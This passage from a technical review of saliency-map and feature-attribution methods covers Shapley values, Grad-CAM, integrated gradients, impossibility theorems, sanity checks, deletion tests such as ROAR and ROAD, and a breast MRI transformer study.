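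where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *j*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the pixels in *S* come before *j*. If someone reveals the pixels one at a time in a random order, φⱼ is therefore the average rise in the score at the moment pixel *j* appears. Even 20 patches have more than a million subsets, so software such as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) estimates the values for images from a sample of subsets or by grouping pixels.

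Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of feature maps, coarse grids whose cells record how strongly a learned pattern occurs in each part of the frame. As Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, describe it, the method carries the gradient of the class score back to this layer and then combines the maps. If *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) is the value of map *k* in one cell, the two steps are

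*w*ₖ = average over all cells of ∂*f* / ∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*),

*M*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)).

The heat map *M* shows which parts of the frame contain patterns that on average raise the score. The standard GoogLeNet averages each feature map and then applies one linear layer, so without the cut-off at zero, the cell values add up to the score before its final conversion to a probability, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM then describes the network's last step exactly. It is less exact about pixels, because each cell responds to a much larger window of the frame than the area it colours, so a cell over the carrot may have a high value because of the board beside it.

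*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods with different origins, including gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, all approximate the network around one input with a simpler function. The methods differ in which neighbouring inputs they consider and how they measure the error of the approximation.

### One function and two sets of correct numbers

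Suppose a network recognises a carrot by its orange root or its green leaves, and either is enough. A toy version is

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂),

where *x*₁ is 1 if the root is visible and 0 if it is not, and *x*₂ does the same for the leaves. In the frame both are visible, so the input is (1, 1) and the score is 1. The baseline is (0, 0), with a score of 0.

| Method | Root | Leaves | Sum |
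|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion of one part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The gradient is 0 because *x*₁ + *x*₂ is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input has no effect. Covering only the root or only the leaves causes no drop, since *f*(0, 1) and *f*(1, 0) are both 1. For integrated gradients, both inputs equal *t* during the fade. The score rises as 2*t* until *t* reaches one half and then stays at 1. Each derivative is therefore 1 in the first half of the fade and 0 in the second, which averages to 0.5. For Shapley values, whichever part is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. Grad-CAM would produce a blank map if the two inputs were the two cells of its only feature map, because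 the average gradient is 0.

Every number in the table is correct by its own definition, but viewers can easily draw a false conclusion from each. The zeros do not mean that the network ignores the carrot, since covering both parts reduces the score to 0. The 0.5 does not mean that covering the root would halve the score. None of these methods reports the useful fact that either part is enough, although covering the parts one at a time and then together would reveal it.

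Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For the function *x*₁ × *x*₂² at the same input and baseline, the Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the score stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Integrated gradients give 1/3 and 2/3, because the score depends more steeply on *x*₂ along the path from the baseline to the input. Both methods divide the same total of 1, and the function does not determine which division is right.

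### Video

Some video networks take a block of consecutive frames as a single input, so each pixel has a position in time as well as in space. The definitions above still apply, with an added index for time. Hiley and colleagues point out that the resulting maps make it hard to tell whether a region matters because of its appearance or its motion. One method they describe, Saliency Tubes, draws the heat as a tube through the stacked frames. Another splits the relevance of each point into a spatial and a temporal part.

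Roy and colleagues (2023) object that image attributions such as Grad-CAM do not account for relationships in space and time and often give coarse explanations. They add that attribution methods for video rely on an external process, which cannot guarantee an explanation close to the optimal one.

The objection about time has limited force against a heat map for GoogLeNet in their own system. GoogLeNet scores each frame separately, so it does no temporal reasoning that the map could leave out. The explanation layer links the frames, and a map of GoogLeNet's score does not cover that step. The objection about optimality applies to methods that train an imitation of the network, but the input gradient is the network's own derivative, so there is no closer approximation to find.

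One could also attribute the whole system's decision to pixels. Gradients would fail because the network's outputs reach the explanation layer as ones and zeros. A tiny change to a pixel almost never flips an output, so the derivative of the layer's probability for "carrot" is zero for almost every frame. Integrated gradients would also be zero, even if the probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 during the fade. Occlusion would still work, since one can cover a patch, run both the network and the layer, and record the change in the marginal. If covering the board lowered the probability of "carrot" while the network's own "carrot" output stayed at 1, the heat map would show a relationship between labels that a map of the network alone cannot.

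### The impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete and linear, and their users often take these two properties as a guarantee of quality. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score on the frame and the average score on the baseline, as in the example, where 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Linearity, as used here, means that if a model's score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

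In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that methods with both properties can be no better than guessing when used, as they commonly are, to infer how the score would change if one feature took a somewhat different value. A doctor might want to know, for example, whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result.

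Three models that depend on a single pixel are enough to show why the inference fails. In each, the pixel's brightness is 0.6 and the baseline is 0.2.

| Model | Score at 0.2 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0.2, which is 0.5 for every model. Yet making the pixel brighter raises the score in one model, lowers it in another and has no effect in the last. If the model whose score rises had a score of 0.8 at the baseline, its attribution would be 0 even though the score would still depend on the pixel. These problems arise because the attribution depends on the baseline, which lies outside the range the user is asking about.

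The general theorem treats the user's inference as a statistical test between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". The test may be any rule that uses only the attribution. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the null hypothesis, that the user correctly keeps that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the alternative, that the user correctly rejects the null hypothesis. The theorem states that

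specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already achieves a sum of 1. Besides completeness and linearity, the proof needs a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood in question and a rich enough class of possible models. The class must contain models that have the given behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, can represent such functions at moderate size.

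This worst-case result shows that the attribution alone does not determine how a model behaves, because another model in the class can have the same attribution and behave differently. It does not show that training tends to produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages for one simple family, *f*(*x*) = *ax*ᵐ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For baselines with mean zero that meet a condition on their spread, the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 disagrees with the slope in more than a quarter of cases. Their tests on trained networks also address how far the worst case applies in practice.

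The theorem does not apply to input gradients, occlusion or Grad-CAM, the most common heat maps, because none of them is complete. This does not show that they are reliable. In the three-model example the gradient gives the right answers, 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient can detect whether a feature matters if the change considered is small enough, but this guarantee does not extend to larger changes. Linear models are another exception, since every method examined in the paper recovers how a linear model behaves.

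Alternatively, the user can test the model directly by changing the feature many times and comparing the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many evaluations this takes for a watermark of 10 pixels and a model whose score never changes faster than its input. Detecting whether a 5 per cent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent, takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. This number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For questions about labels, the single-frame explanation layer needs only a few fast computations. A user who wants to know how the probability of "carrot" depends on "cut" can compute it under both values of "cut" instead of inferring it from a summary.

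### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, analyze methods that the earlier theorem does not cover. They consider a person who knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction for one input. Many functions in the class are compatible with that prediction. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of compatible functions. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

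By this standard, input gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. The proof starts with a function that fits some random labels and changes it in a tiny region around the explained input so that its gradient there matches the explanation. The region is too small to include the labelled points, so the function still fits them, and the set of functions consistent with the explanation is no less complex than the whole class. Günther and colleagues obtain similar negative results for Shapley values on decision trees of unlimited depth.

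Under stronger assumptions, the same methods become informative. Gradients do so if the function has limited slope and curvature, and Shapley values do so for shallow trees. Alternatively, the provider can attest that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. A gradient that is valid throughout that region rules out a hidden bend in the function there.

Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances current post-hoc explanations are "meaningless", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The gradient fully determines the slope at the explained input, and that may be all a user wants to know. Their measure does not count this because it concerns the function as a whole. The measure also depends on background knowledge. Trained image networks belong to a narrower class than all differentiable functions, although nobody has a good description of that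 class. Their analysis is about tabular data, and they leave its implications for images to future work.

Their definition also applies to explanations other than pixel attributions. An explanation that only repeats the prediction, such as the cooking system's top-ranked triple, is perfectly faithful but does not rule out any function.

Another response is to give up one of the conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as overly restrictive but keeps linearity. It starts from indicator functions, which are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, because the right attribution for them is easier to agree on. It then combines the attributions of these pieces to get the attribution of a full model. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to this method, but that does not show that the method works.

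*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines how importance rankings change when a model is retrained. When two inputs are strongly correlated, two equally good models may rank their importance in opposite orders. No single ranking can then match both models, so a ranking has to give up faithfulness, stability under retraining or the ordering of some pairs. This short argument is sound, but the rest of the paper needs some caution because it misreports Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Shapley values have both. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the problem could well arise for images. It would not make a heat map unfaithful to the network it describes, but a developer should not expect the map to stay the same after retraining.

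### Must a separate explanation be unfaithful?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges designers to build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation that agreed completely with the model would be equal to it, so nobody would need the original. A separate, simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If a decision tree matches a network on 95 of 100 frames, it misdescribes the network's decisions on the other 5, and the user cannot tell which frames those are.

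The argument is convincing for explanations that imitate the model's decisions. But an input gradient describes one property of the network rather than imitating its decisions, and that description can be exact even though it omits nearly everything else. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) make this reply in general form in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, where they treat post-hoc explanations as statistics of functions, comparable to the mean of a dataset. A town's mean income leaves out almost all the information about its residents, but it is not false. It misleads only when someone takes it for something else, such as the income of a typical resident.

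On this view, a summary need only answer a stated question correctly, but people must understand the question. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it expresses an intuitive concept and is clearly linked to that concept. A counterfactual explanation meets this standard because it answers the question of what would have to change for the decision to be different. Most attribution methods do not meet it. They are all presented as measures of feature importance, yet they give very different results, so they cannot all express the same concept.

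Shapley values follow from a short list of desirable properties, but this supports the method only if the concept it is meant to capture requires those properties. Bordt and colleagues accept this type of argument in principle: if any reasonable version of a concept must have certain properties, and only one formula has them, the formula captures the concept. But someone who wants to know what would happen if a pixel changed has no reason to require completeness, one of these properties, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that completeness can hide the answer.

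The reply to Rudin therefore works for methods that answer a clear question, but it does little to defend a heat map labelled only "important regions". Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, point out that interpretable models, Rudin's alternative, also need explaining. The path through a decision tree can include many tests that made no difference to the decision, and a reader has to work out which ones did. The same is true of a cutset network. The cooking system follows Rudin's advice only in its upper layer, since the GoogLeNet beneath it remains a black box.

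### What replaces a missing pixel

Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all require a substitute for the pixels they remove, because a network cannot process a frame with missing pixels. Black is a popular choice, but in integrated gradients each attribution contains the factor *x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ, so with a black baseline every black pixel receives exactly 0. The black handle of a knife would receive 0 even if the knife were decisive for "cut". Covering a patch with a black square may also create a shape that the network has never seen, and the score may drop because of the square rather than the loss of the pixels beneath it.

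A more principled approach averages the score over many possible replacements drawn from a probability distribution. Günther and colleagues describe the two usual versions of this average for Shapley values. Let *x*_S be the visible pixels and *X*_R the rest.

- The interventional version draws *X*_R from its overall distribution, regardless of what is visible: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_R)].
- The observational version draws *X*_R from its distribution given the visible pixels: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_R) | *x*_S].

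The observational version of a heat map relies on probabilistic queries, because predicting what could be behind a patch from the rest of the frame is a conditional query on a joint model over pixels. If the frame shows a cutting board and a knife, such a model will fill the gap between them with something that people cut, whereas the interventional version might insert part of a refrigerator.

The choice between the versions can change which objects get credit. Suppose carrots and boards always appear together, in half of all frames, and the network responds only to the carrot, so *f* = *x*₁. In a frame with both, the interventional Shapley values are 0.5 for the carrot and 0 for the board, because revealing the carrot raises the average score from 0.5 to 1 in either order and revealing the board changes nothing. The observational values are 0.25 each, because the board's presence implies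 the carrot's, so whichever object is revealed first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1.

Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Supporters of the interventional version argue that the board should get no credit because the network ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues mention earlier examples in which the observational version gives large attributions to completely irrelevant features. Critics of the interventional version object that it tests the network on frames that never occur, such as a carrot patch surrounded by pixels from a random video, where the network's behaviour may be erratic and of no practical interest. Günther and colleagues note that the interventional version is much easier to estimate and is the one people mostly use.

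The interventional version is better for a developer who wants to know what the network responds to. If the network above responded only to the board instead (*f* = *x*₂), the interventional values would become 0 and 0.5, but the observational values would remain 0.25 each. The observational version misses the difference because it evaluates a network only on frames that can occur, and the two networks agree on all of those frames. Queries on the explanation layer have the same limitation. For a user who wants to know which parts of the scene are evidence for a carrot, however, crediting the board is correct.

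A joint model over pixels is also much harder to build than one over 28 labels, because a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Any error in how the model represents kitchens affects the explanation, even if the software computes every conditional probability exactly. Even with an exact joint model, the average must in practice be estimated from samples, with some sampling error, because no efficient method is known for averaging an arbitrary deep network over such a distribution.

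### Sets of pixels that are enough for the decision

With a distribution over replacements, one can give up numbers for single pixels and look for a small set that secures the decision. A probabilistic sufficient explanation is a set *S* of features for which

P(the decision stays the same | *x*_S) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold such as 0.95. Izza and colleagues call such sets relevant sets or probabilistic abductive explanations. With δ = 1 and every combination of feature values possible, the features in *S* guarantee the decision whatever the others are. Izza and colleagues value this rigour, and they criticise saliency maps and methods such as SHAP as unsound because they give no such guarantee. But the guaranteed sets are often too large to be of use to a person, and allowing a small probability of failure makes them smaller.

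In the example of the root and the leaves, suppose the system reports a carrot when the score is 1. Then the root alone and the leaves alone are each a sufficient set with probability 1. Together, these two explanations show that either part is enough, which the attributions of 0 and 0.5 did not show. The threshold δ must be chosen with care. If each part is visible in half of all frames, independently of the other, the system reports a carrot in 75 per cent of frames. With δ = 0.7, the empty set is therefore sufficient, and the explanation would be that the system usually reports a carrot.

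Finding the smallest such set is extremely hard in general. Checking one candidate set requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways to fill in the missing features, and the number of candidate sets to check grows exponentially with the number of features. Izza and colleagues report that, for classifiers expressed as logical circuits, the decision version of the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines this kind of search with a counting problem at every step.

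They avoid this problem by accepting locally minimal sets, in which dropping any single feature takes the probability below δ. Finding such a set takes polynomial time for decision trees. It also does for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, as long as the numbers involved are not too large. A locally minimal set may still contain an unnecessary group of features, because fixing fewer features can raise the probability. Suppose a system reports whether two patches match, and the patches are both dark in 80 per cent of frames, both bright in 5 per cent and different in the remaining 15, with either patch equally likely to be the bright one. In a frame with two bright patches, fixing both guarantees the decision "match". Fixing one gives "match" a probability of 0.05 / 0.125 = 0.4, but fixing neither gives 0.85. In the experiments of Izza and colleagues,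 locally minimal sets usually contained no such unnecessary group.

None of these efficient cases covers a deep network with thousands of input pixels. The dispute about the distribution also applies here, because if boards and carrots always appear together, the board is a sufficient set even for a network that does not use boards.

The method looks more practical for the cooking system's explanation layer, which has only 28 inputs. A program could start with all 28 network outputs, drop any one whose removal leaves the decision secure, and repeat until no further removal passes the test. This takes at most 406 tests. Each test would sample replacements for the missing outputs and recompute the decision, which is a fast MAP computation in the single-frame model. For example, the outputs "cut" and "cutting board" might be enough for the decision "carrot" with probability 0.95. The existing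 layer cannot supply the replacements, because it models the labels given the network's outputs but not the distribution of those outputs. A developer would have to train a second joint model to generate them.

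## Tests of saliency maps on trained networks

Proofs about whole classes of functions do not settle how heat maps behave on the networks people train. Researchers have tested this by scrambling the network to see whether the map changes, by erasing the pixels the map marks, by building tasks where they know what the network must use, and by comparing the map with a region an expert outlined. Each test has its own faults, and a saliency method that does well on one may do badly on another.

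### Scrambling the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses an edge detector to show why this needs testing. An edge detector is a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, and it involves no network. Yet from a photograph of a bird it produces an outline of the bird, which a viewer could mistake for the reason a classifier labelled the photograph "bird".

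Their weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and moving towards the pixels, and compares the map after each step with the original. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Their label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps resemble those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot be showing how the images relate to their correct labels.

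Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass, which makes the map look cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

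For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird remained recognisable after several rounds of scrambling. They also computed a rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the sign of each attribution, but when they kept the sign, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The factor *x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ in the method's formula explains the difference. Scrambling the network randomises the gradients but not this factor, which is the image itself when the baseline is black, so the image remains visible in the map.

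The result for Grad-CAM is less clear when measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window. On this index, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did, although the paper counts only Guided Backprop as a failure.

### What a changed map can prove

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows one digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else, and an accurate method would then produce similar maps for both. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where a single object often fills the centre.

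They therefore trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On ordinary digits, Guided Backprop's maps for this network differed clearly from its maps for a random one, so it passed this test after failing the earlier one. This shows that one failure on one task is a poor reason to reject a method for every task. Guided Backprop is still not reliable in general, since its maps for Inception v3 stayed largely the same when every trained weight was randomized.

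Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one factor in the formula for SSIM:

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies within a window, σ_AB measures how much they vary together, and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB and the whole factor are both about zero, which counts as a complete change. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Input gradients of deep networks look much like noise, so part of their success in the weight test may come from this resemblance.

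A faithful map should also keep some of its features when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a plain tabletop, no change above them can make the network respond to it, so the tabletop should stay blank on the map. Areas that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for a single unit with random weights. If one group of inputs is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6 per cent. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Randomising a single layer of ResNet-34 left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have changed little.

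Binder and colleagues then compared the weight test with an erasure test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced each image's highest-scoring regions, one at a time, with a blurred copy and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. Guided Backprop did much better than input gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it at each unit, also did better. The two results are compatible if Guided Backprop marks whatever activates the lower layers. In a photograph of one object, those areas probably matter for the answer. In a kitchen frame with a carrot, a knife and a board, the map might not separate evidence for "carrot" from evidence for "cut".

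Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether scrambling has any effect on a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. In one version, they averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removed much of the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient-based methods scored worse, but the largest gap between methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise in the maps explains only part of the differences.

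Their other version drops the comparison between maps. It calculates the entropy of each map's values, a number that is high when the values spread evenly over many levels, and measures the relative rise after every weight has become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

A method that produces noise in both cases shows no rise and gets no credit. None of the ten methods was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. The measure depends only on how often each value occurs in a map, so shuffling the map's pixels would leave its score unchanged, and the measure therefore can't show whether the map marks the right place.

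### Erasing the marked pixels

A deletion test directly measures whether a saliency map locates the pixels the network relies on. The test removes the pixels the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is right, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. Like occlusion, both tests need a substitute for the missing pixels, and the choice of substitute can determine the result.

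In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed, so most of the original network's loss of accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with damaged pictures. A heat map could therefore do well on a deletion test because erasing the pixels it highlights produces especially strange images.

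A small artificial dataset shows that, without retraining, the test can give a good score to an entirely wrong map. Each example has 16 inputs, of which only 4 carry information about the answer. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless inputs first, so removing inputs in that order should not reduce accuracy until 75 per cent are gone. Accuracy dropped early without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level up to 75 per cent and then fell.

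Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). For each method, they erase the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch and measure the loss of accuracy. They tested 18 variants of the methods on three photograph datasets and trained five networks for each setting. Input gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, worked far better than random choice.

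ROAR can misjudge a map because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the map describes the original one. Suppose a network recognises carrots only by the cutting board beneath them, and a faithful map marks the board. If one erases the board from every frame and retrains, the new network can learn to use the carrot, so accuracy hardly falls and ROAR gives the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a loss, and they test several levels of erasure in the hope of seeing a sharp drop once all copies of the information are gone. This helps when the map also ranks the other copies highly, but a faithful map will not do so if the original network never used them. The new network can also learn from the erasure itself, for example by recognising a carrot from a hole in its exact shape.

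ROAR also favours smooth maps, because a network can estimate a single missing pixel from its neighbours but has no nearby pixels to use inside a large hole. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment on small photographs that is consistent with this. Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. With integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, by contrast, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Some of the poor results for finely detailed maps may therefore come from their scattered pixels.

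To avoid retraining, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes ROAD (remove and debias). It replaces each removed pixel with a linear estimate from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, so that the original network can be tested on images that look less damaged. The resulting rankings of methods were close to those with retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. This makes retraining largely unnecessary, but it does not show that either ranking is correct. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

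### Networks whose evidence is known

Researchers can avoid these problems by designing a task in which only one part of the image predicts the label. If the network is nearly always right, it must be using that part, so the researchers know where a correct map should be bright.

Yona and Greenfeld built several such tasks. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. For the same picture, both input gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. This is stronger evidence than a change in the map alone, because each map highlighted what its network was trained to identify.

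They also placed two small photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon. The espresso belonged to a group of five classes that determined the label, and the baboon belonged to a group that did not affect it. Maps for a random network and for one not yet trained on the task covered both photographs. After training, the maps from both methods concentrated on the espresso.

The evidence is a set of example maps rather than a score over many images, and the network for paired photographs was right only about 77 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the researchers could not be sure which photograph it had used. The tasks are also easy for a heat map because the alternatives are large and far apart. A method that finds the espresso in one half of an image might still be unable to tell whether a network used a carrot or the board it touches.

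Saliency maps have even more difficulty showing that something is absent. In the half-digit task, the evidence for "bottom half missing" is an area of black pixels. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would miss this area entirely, just as they would miss a black knife handle. Planting a visible feature would never expose this fault. Success with a planted feature also does not show that developers can use maps to find faults they do not already suspect.

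### Overlap with an expert's outline

Medical images offer a reference that takes less work to obtain, because radiologists often outline the abnormality. One can then compute how much the bright part of a map overlaps the outline. A common measure divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

A saliency map can match a lesion poorly either because it highlights something else when the network used the lesion, or because it correctly shows that the network used something else, such as a marker that one hospital places on its scans. A good match is also ambiguous, because an edge detector will highlight a lesion with a sharp border without using the network at all.

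Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration therefore treat overlap as a measure of plausibility and assess fidelity separately in *Evaluating Explainability*, their framework for medical devices. Their case study uses saliency maps to explain a lesion detector on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain one lesion at an exactly known position. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records the effect on its output, overlapped with the lesions much more than Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern in the network's feature maps. Because the images are synthetic, errors in the lesion outlines cannot explain the difference. But the detector may not have used the whole lesion, or may have used other parts of the image too, so the comparison still concerns plausibility.

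In the case study, Lago and colleagues changed the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images. The detector's accuracy remained stable, but the similarity between the maps fluctuated noticeably. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a network can reach the same answer from different evidence. A clinician who saw the highlighted area move, though, could not tell whether the evidence had changed or only the map.

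When a saliency map poorly matches a lesion, the map may be wrong or the network may rely on other parts of the image. A developer can distinguish these causes by covering the lesion. If the network's score barely changes, the network did not need the lesion, and a map that highlights other areas may be right. The result still depends on what replaces the covered pixels, but the test needs only one region per image and no ranking of pixels.

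### Current vision transformers: a study of breast MRI

Most of the early tests used convolutional networks. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and use attention weights to control how information passes between them. Developers still use the weight test on these networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, presents a transformer designed to show each patch's contribution, randomises its layers and finds that the maps change greatly. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. By Binder and colleagues' argument, the result shows that the maps depend on the network, but not that they mark the right patches.

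In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the result of a deletion test depends on its design. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, with 116 as the test set, and the network classified 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. They compared seven kinds of saliency map by removing patches in steps of 5 per cent and calculating the area under the confidence curve.

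The tests used four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced it with a uniform shade, which was an extreme black, an extreme white or the lowest intensity in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's computation, so it needs no substitute. The table gives the results for four saliency methods and for a random order of patches. Lower values are better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
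|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat a random order by 0.176 and HiResCAM beats it by 0.095. A developer who tested only with black patches could easily conclude that none of the maps contained much information about the network.

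This seems to be because black patches disabled the network almost immediately, wherever they were. A network that gives the same three probabilities whatever the input has an average confidence of one third in the correct class over the three classes, and the black scores were close to this, at about 0.35. Such a failure is unsurprising because the extreme shades lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. Attention masking is a better test for a transformer, though a network that normally receives every patch may still behave oddly when many are missing.

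The choice of replacement had a much smaller effect on which method ranked first. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention from all layers and weights it by gradients, led Grad-CAM by 0.001 with black patches. Grad-CAM led by 0.010 with white patches and by 0.004 with the lowest intensity, and the two tied with attention masking. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in every case. Poolpol and colleagues say that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but for these two methods the data are also compatible with no difference. There is much stronger evidence that the replacement changes the distance from a random order.

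Over the first 30 per cent of removals, which take out the patches a map marks most strongly, Gradient Attention Rollout had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.110 against 0.117. Grad-CAM did better on the full insertion test, scoring 0.637 against 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.505 for a random order. The gaps between the two methods are also small compared with the uncertainty.

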